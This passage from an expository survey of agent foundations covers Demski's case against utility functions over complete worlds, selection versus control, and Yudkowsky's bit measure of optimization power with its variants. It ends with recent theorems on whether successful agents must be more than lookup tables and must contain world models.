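All these domains consist of fully specified objects. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against the most ambitious version, which he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a rational agent has a computable function that assigns a utility to every complete physical state of the universe. An agent that cares about beauty or consciousness would then need a function that can detect them in an arrangement of particles.

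Demski's other argument concerns computability. Suppose someone gets 10 units of utility if she ever pushes a button, and −10 if she never does. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day she pushes the button and a 0 for every other day. A program can calculate the utility by reading the string until it finds a 1. But if she never pushes the button, the program never stops, because any finite run of zeros might still have a 1 after it. No program can compute this utility function for every world, even though the function is easy to state.

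To show how an agent can do without complete worlds, Demski uses a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. (His own position rests more on *logical induction*, under which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that bettors can't too easily exploit.) In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, *propositions* receive both a probability P and a desirability D. If A and B can't both be true, then

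D(A or B) = [P(A) × D(A) + P(B) × D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In the umbrella example, "she leaves it and it rains" has a desirability of −10, and "she leaves it and it stays dry" has a desirability of 0. If the chance of rain is 0.4, "she leaves it" has a desirability of −4. This is the same as the expected value calculated earlier, but the theory doesn't require a most detailed level of description. She could divide "it rains" into light and heavy rain, and keep dividing those without end, as long as the desirability at each level is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities at the level below.

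In the button example, the agent gets a utility of 10 if she ever pushes the button and −10 if she never does. To calculate her expected utility, she needs only her current probability p that she will ever push it, which gives 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Suppose p starts at 3/4, and she thinks that if she ever pushes the button, there is a 50% chance that she does so on the first day, 25% on the second, and so on. Her expected utility is 5 at the start, 2 after one day without pushing, and about −1.4 after two. Pushing the button now gives her 10, so she should push it at once.

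A critical review published with the essay objects that the theory doesn't cover how an agent should form its propositions, or how it should revise their desirabilities when its ideas about physics change. The reviewer points to another theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which handles such changes and keeps a utility function, though it has its own drawbacks. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and argues that the essay's theory often can't handle them anyway. Suppose a machine picks a random computer program and pushes the button when the program halts. Running the program shows what the machine does on each day. But the probability that the machine ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute, so the machine's expected utility is uncomputable too.

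Demski later called the contrast a "false dichotomy for illustration" and agreed that a utility function on worlds doesn't have to be computable. His treatment of the button doesn't require rejecting such functions, since someone who assigns 10 or −10 to each complete world also gets 20p − 10. The argument about description is stronger, because the flat-hunter can value a short journey without first deciding how much she values every arrangement of particles in which she has one.

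## Choosing from a set and steering a process

The flat-hunter can look at ten flats and then rent the best one. Someone driving to catch a flight makes a single journey and can't go back to try another turning. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, treats these as two kinds of optimization. *Selection* scores many candidates and keeps one, while *control* steers a single course of events.

### Many candidates or one course

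Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a computer search method. Suppose engineers use it to design a bridge. The program constructs a design, scores it, tries another, and after many rounds outputs a single design. A bad design along the way wastes only computing time and doesn't change the score of any later design.

A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It uses sensors and fins to steer along a single path. Each turn affects where it can go next, and nobody finds out how the other paths would have ended.

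The search has to apply the scoring function to every candidate, so the program must contain the function in some form. The missile may have no scoring function. It could follow a fixed rule, such as "turn towards the heat", while its engineers judge the rule by how far the missile misses. The chosen bridge is also easy to compare with a randomly chosen design, but comparing the missile's flight with other flights requires assumptions about what else could have happened.

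The gambler with the two-armed machine is a borderline case. She can pull either arm at any time, as in a search, but Demski counts her problem as control because a bad pull loses her money as well as giving her information. If she had enough free practice pulls, she could find the better arm first, and the problem would become selection.

Selection and control can each contain the other. A chess program has to play one game without taking moves back, which is control, but it chooses each move by scoring many possible continuations, which is selection. It scores those continuations in its model of the game, while the result depends on the actual opponent. Conversely, engineers often find a good controller for a robot by testing thousands of candidates in a simulation. A search can also need control when its tests can't be undone. If every test of a design destroys a car, the choice of what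 to test next matters.

Some readers of Demski's essay thought the deeper difference was between internal search and outward behaviour. A thermostat steers the temperature without searching, while a chess program with a bad model of the rules searches and still loses. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation gets the best answer without trying any candidates. Demski partly agrees, since the idea of selection describes what happens inside a system and control mostly doesn't, and suggests that the two may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. The readers' distinction is better for explaining how a system works, but Demski's is more useful for deciding how much a mistake matters, because a bad turn in flight does harm that a bad candidate in a search doesn't, whatever mechanism produced it.

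### Measuring success in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of success that needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to count them:

bits = −log₂(share of possibilities at least as good as the one reached).

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely possibilities and a process reaches the fourth best. The share of possibilities at least as good as that one is 4/1,024 = 1/256, so the score is 8 bits. The best possibility scores 10 bits and the worst scores 0. Each halving of the share adds one bit. Any increasing transformation of the utilities leaves the score unchanged.

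If the possibilities aren't equally likely, the share becomes the probability of doing at least as well without the optimizer. The score depends heavily on this *baseline*. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room comfortable, and the ranking has only two levels, comfortable and uncomfortable. The thermostat scores 8 bits in winter, when the unheated room would be comfortable one hour in 256, but only 1 bit in May, when it would be comfortable half the time.

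The baseline is also hard to define. Anyone who knows about the thermostat already expects the room to be comfortable, so the thermostat achieves nothing when measured against that expectation. We have to compare the room with how it would be without the thermostat but with the same weather and walls. That is easy to imagine here, but there is no general rule for removing an optimizer from a model of the world while keeping the rest.

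The measure also doesn't capture difficulty. If one button brings about the best possible world and the one next to it produces a taco, pressing the first scores far more bits, although both are equally easy to press. Yudkowsky accepts that it measures how improbable a result is and that effort is a separate matter.

A high score is not always evidence of an optimizer. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that none was at work, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

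The choice of ranking also has to be independent of the result. If 30 coin flips produce a jumbled sequence, a ranking that puts exactly that sequence first gives it 30 bits. Yudkowsky also answers this version of the triviality objection by requiring the ranking to be simple. This ranking isn't simple, because specifying the favoured sequence takes about 30 bits too.

### Adding utilities

A ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 9 and 10. Reaching the second-best outcome scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits, and would score the same if that outcome's utility were 1 instead of 9. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) argues that almost matching the best outcome should count for more.

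Averaging bits can also favour the wrong action:

| Action | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Get the outcome worth 9 for certain | 9 | 0.58 |
| Even chance of the outcomes worth 0 and 10 | 5 | 0.79 |

The average treats bits as if they were utilities. But the baseline determines their sizes, and the chooser's attitude to gambles does not.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that uses utilities and stays the same under positive linear transformations of them. One candidate measures each utility from that of the worst outcome, then replaces the share of probability with a share of expected utility. In the example, the best outcome contributes 10 of the three outcomes' total of 19 units, so reaching it scores −log₂(10/19), or 0.93 bits. Reaching the second best scores zero, because the best and second best together contribute all 19 units. The second best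 would still score zero if its utility were 1, so the candidate fails in the kind of case that motivated it.

The candidate has another defect, which is that an impossible outcome can change the score. Suppose we add a disaster with a utility of minus one million and a probability of zero. All three original outcomes are now about a million units above the worst, so each contributes about a third of the total, and the score for reaching the best rises to 1.58 bits. This is what the ranking alone would give. (The post claims that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but the formula doesn't have this effect.)

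Another approach, from John Wentworth, gives each outcome x a probability proportional to 2 to the power u(x). Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome, in a code designed for those probabilities. But each extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit, so a bit here is just the utility function's arbitrary unit, and doubling all the utilities doubles the savings.

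These failures have a common cause. If a measure averages over outcomes and always ranks actions in the same order as expected utility, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it must be a positive linear transformation of the utility function, that is, the same utilities on a different scale.

### Ranking whole processes

A score in bits applies to a single result, but a process passes through a series of situations, called a *trajectory*. Suppose a patient can be in bad, fair or excellent health, scored 1, 4 and 10. Treatment A keeps her in fair health for three months. Treatment B leaves her in bad health for two months and in excellent health in the third.

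| Criterion | Treatment A | Treatment B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final month | 4 | 10 | B |
| Worst month | 4 | 1 | A |
| Sum | 12 | 12 | tie |
| Sum of squared scores | 48 | 102 | B |
| Sum of square roots | 6.0 | 5.2 | A |

All five rows use the same ranking of health. The first two criteria depend only on that ranking, but they give different results. The sum also depends on the sizes of the scores, so squaring them or taking their square roots changes the result.

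A ranking of situations is enough to tell whether a trajectory is moving up the ranking. As *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page in the wiki of the research group Dovetail, notes, telling which of two trajectories moves up more strongly usually takes more information, such as probabilities or utilities.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) leaves a more general version of this question open. Altair wants to compare policies (strategies) by running each one in many environments, which gives each policy a collection of trajectories. Expected utility is the most natural way to score a collection, but Altair suspects something weaker would be enough. It isn't clear when a ranking of situations can produce a sufficiently informative ranking of these collections.

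Dominance ranks one policy at least as high as another if its situation is at least as good at every moment in every environment. When chance is involved, we can also compare some policies by their final results. One policy does at least as well as another if, for every level in the ranking of situations, it is at least as likely to end at that level or above. But both rules leave many pairs unranked. Dominance can't rank the two treatments, and the second rule can't compare a certainty of fair health with an even chance of bad or excellent health.

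Even the word "ideal" is ambiguous for processes. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* lists several things it could mean, given a ranking of situations:

- The process ends at the top of the ranking.
- It starts at the bottom and ends at the top.
- It goes from the bottom to the top in the shortest possible time.
- It does better than every other process in some class, by a chosen measure.

A treatment that takes a patient from fair to excellent health is ideal only in the first sense, unless it also does better than the other treatments in its class. One that leaves her in fair health could still be ideal in the fourth sense, if no other treatment in the class does as well. A class may also have no ideal member. Dovetail suggests that computable agents might approach the performance of an ideal uncomputable one without any of them being the best, just as no fraction below π is the largest.

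### A look-up table and a planner

Suppose two people play noughts and crosses. One has memorized a reply to every position, and the other works out each reply by thinking ahead. If their replies always match, they have the same strategy and get the same results against every opponent, so any function that scores only results will rank them equally. The difference would show on a larger board, where the first player has no memorized replies but the second can still think ahead.

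Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* states the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably also has the structure of one. Altair's working idea of that structure has three parts: a model of the world, a way of planning, and a representation of what the agent values. To look for a connection between success and structure, Altair proposes filtering all possible policies:

1. Run every policy in every environment of a varied class. The variety matters because a simple rule may be enough for a narrow class. In mazes without loops, for example, keeping to the left-hand wall always leads to the exit.
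2. Discard the policies whose performance falls below a threshold.
3. Discard the policies whose descriptions are too long. This is meant to remove look-up tables.

A table needs a row for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations at each step, the thirtieth step alone requires over a billion rows. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg had already made this objection to storing a plan for every situation, and argued that a system needs to do some reasoning while it acts.

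Altair hopes that policies will need more agent structure to pass the filter as the runs get longer, the performance threshold rises and the length limit falls. Altair doesn't yet call this a conjecture, because "agent structure" still has no definition. The length limit can't fall below the length of an actual agent, or nothing that performs well may be left. Limiting length seems a good way to remove tables, but it less clearly favours planning, since a rule like "keep to the left-hand wall" is much shorter than a program that draws a map and plans a route.

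### What has been proved since

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates how short a table can be. If a table stores D inputs and D outputs, all different, it needs 2D distinct codes, which take at least

2D × log₂(2D)

bits in total. Suppose a program receives strings of digits and returns each one with a thousand zeros added. If it answers 1,000 suitable inputs correctly, a table would need about 22,000 bits. A program of 5,000 bits that passes this test therefore can't be a table.

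The program might still contain a lookup table. For example, a program can square the last digit of any whole number by isolating the digit and looking up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood counts this as really computing the function, because the first step uses a fact about the function instead of storing every case. So the bound rules out a pure table but doesn't show what the program does instead.

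A high score in a fixed, finite environment can't rule out that a policy is a lookup table, since a large enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible score. Cross (2026), in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, therefore studies how performance grows as the environment does. Suppose a robot has to follow sequences of directions such as "left, left, right", and its score is the number of different sequences it can follow. One robot always turns left. Another has a table of all sequences of up to ten turns, and always turns left when given a longer one. A third reads the directions.

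| Longest directions | Always left | Table, then left | Reads the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 10 | 2,046 | 2,046 |
| 20 turns | 20 | 2,056 | 2,097,150 |

After ten turns, the table no longer helps, and the first robot gains only as fast as the one that always turns left. Cross proves the general result that, in the long run, the performance of a finite table with a default action can't grow faster than that of the policy that always takes the default action. A policy whose performance grows faster in the long run than that of every such constant policy therefore can't be a finite table with a default action.

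Cross also shows what this implies when the policy is carried out by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. A policy that isn't a table must give each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs. The automaton can do this only by returning to earlier states, so it must contain at least two cycles that sort inputs. (A single loop through two states with different actions counts as two.) Cross acknowledges that this is still a long way from agent structure. For example, a simple counter that alternates between two actions has such a loop.

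Other theorems concern the information a successful agent must have. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers environments that look the same at a point where they require different actions. Suppose two buildings have identical lobbies, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A robot that nearly always does well in both must reach the two lobbies with different memories, or at least with different probabilities of having each memory. Otherwise it would turn left equally often in both. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results for agents that do well only on average, using tasks in which they bet on what will happen.

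Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, go further and recover the probabilities of an environment from an agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. We ask the agent to achieve one of two goals over ten attempts, and to press a button first to show which one it is pursuing:

- The door opens at most k times.
- The door opens more than k times.

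For k = 6, the first goal has a probability of 35%, so a good agent pursues the second. For k = 7, the first has a probability of 62%, so it pursues the first. The switch at 7 out of 10 shows that the door opens about 70% of the time. More attempts make the estimate more accurate. Richens and colleagues prove that the method works for any agent whose success rate on all such goals is close enough to the best possible. In their experiments, it worked well even when agents failed completely at some goals. It doesn't work for agents that pursue only goals for the next step, because their choices need not reveal any of the probabilities.

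The original theorem assumed that agents never randomize and can observe everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomize, the proof requires that their success rate on each goal be more than half the best possible rate.

These results show that the agent's choices contain a model of its environment, in the sense that someone could work out the probabilities from them. They don't show that the agent consults a model when it chooses, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that it does. Someone could work out the same 70% from a large enough table listing the correct button for every value of k.
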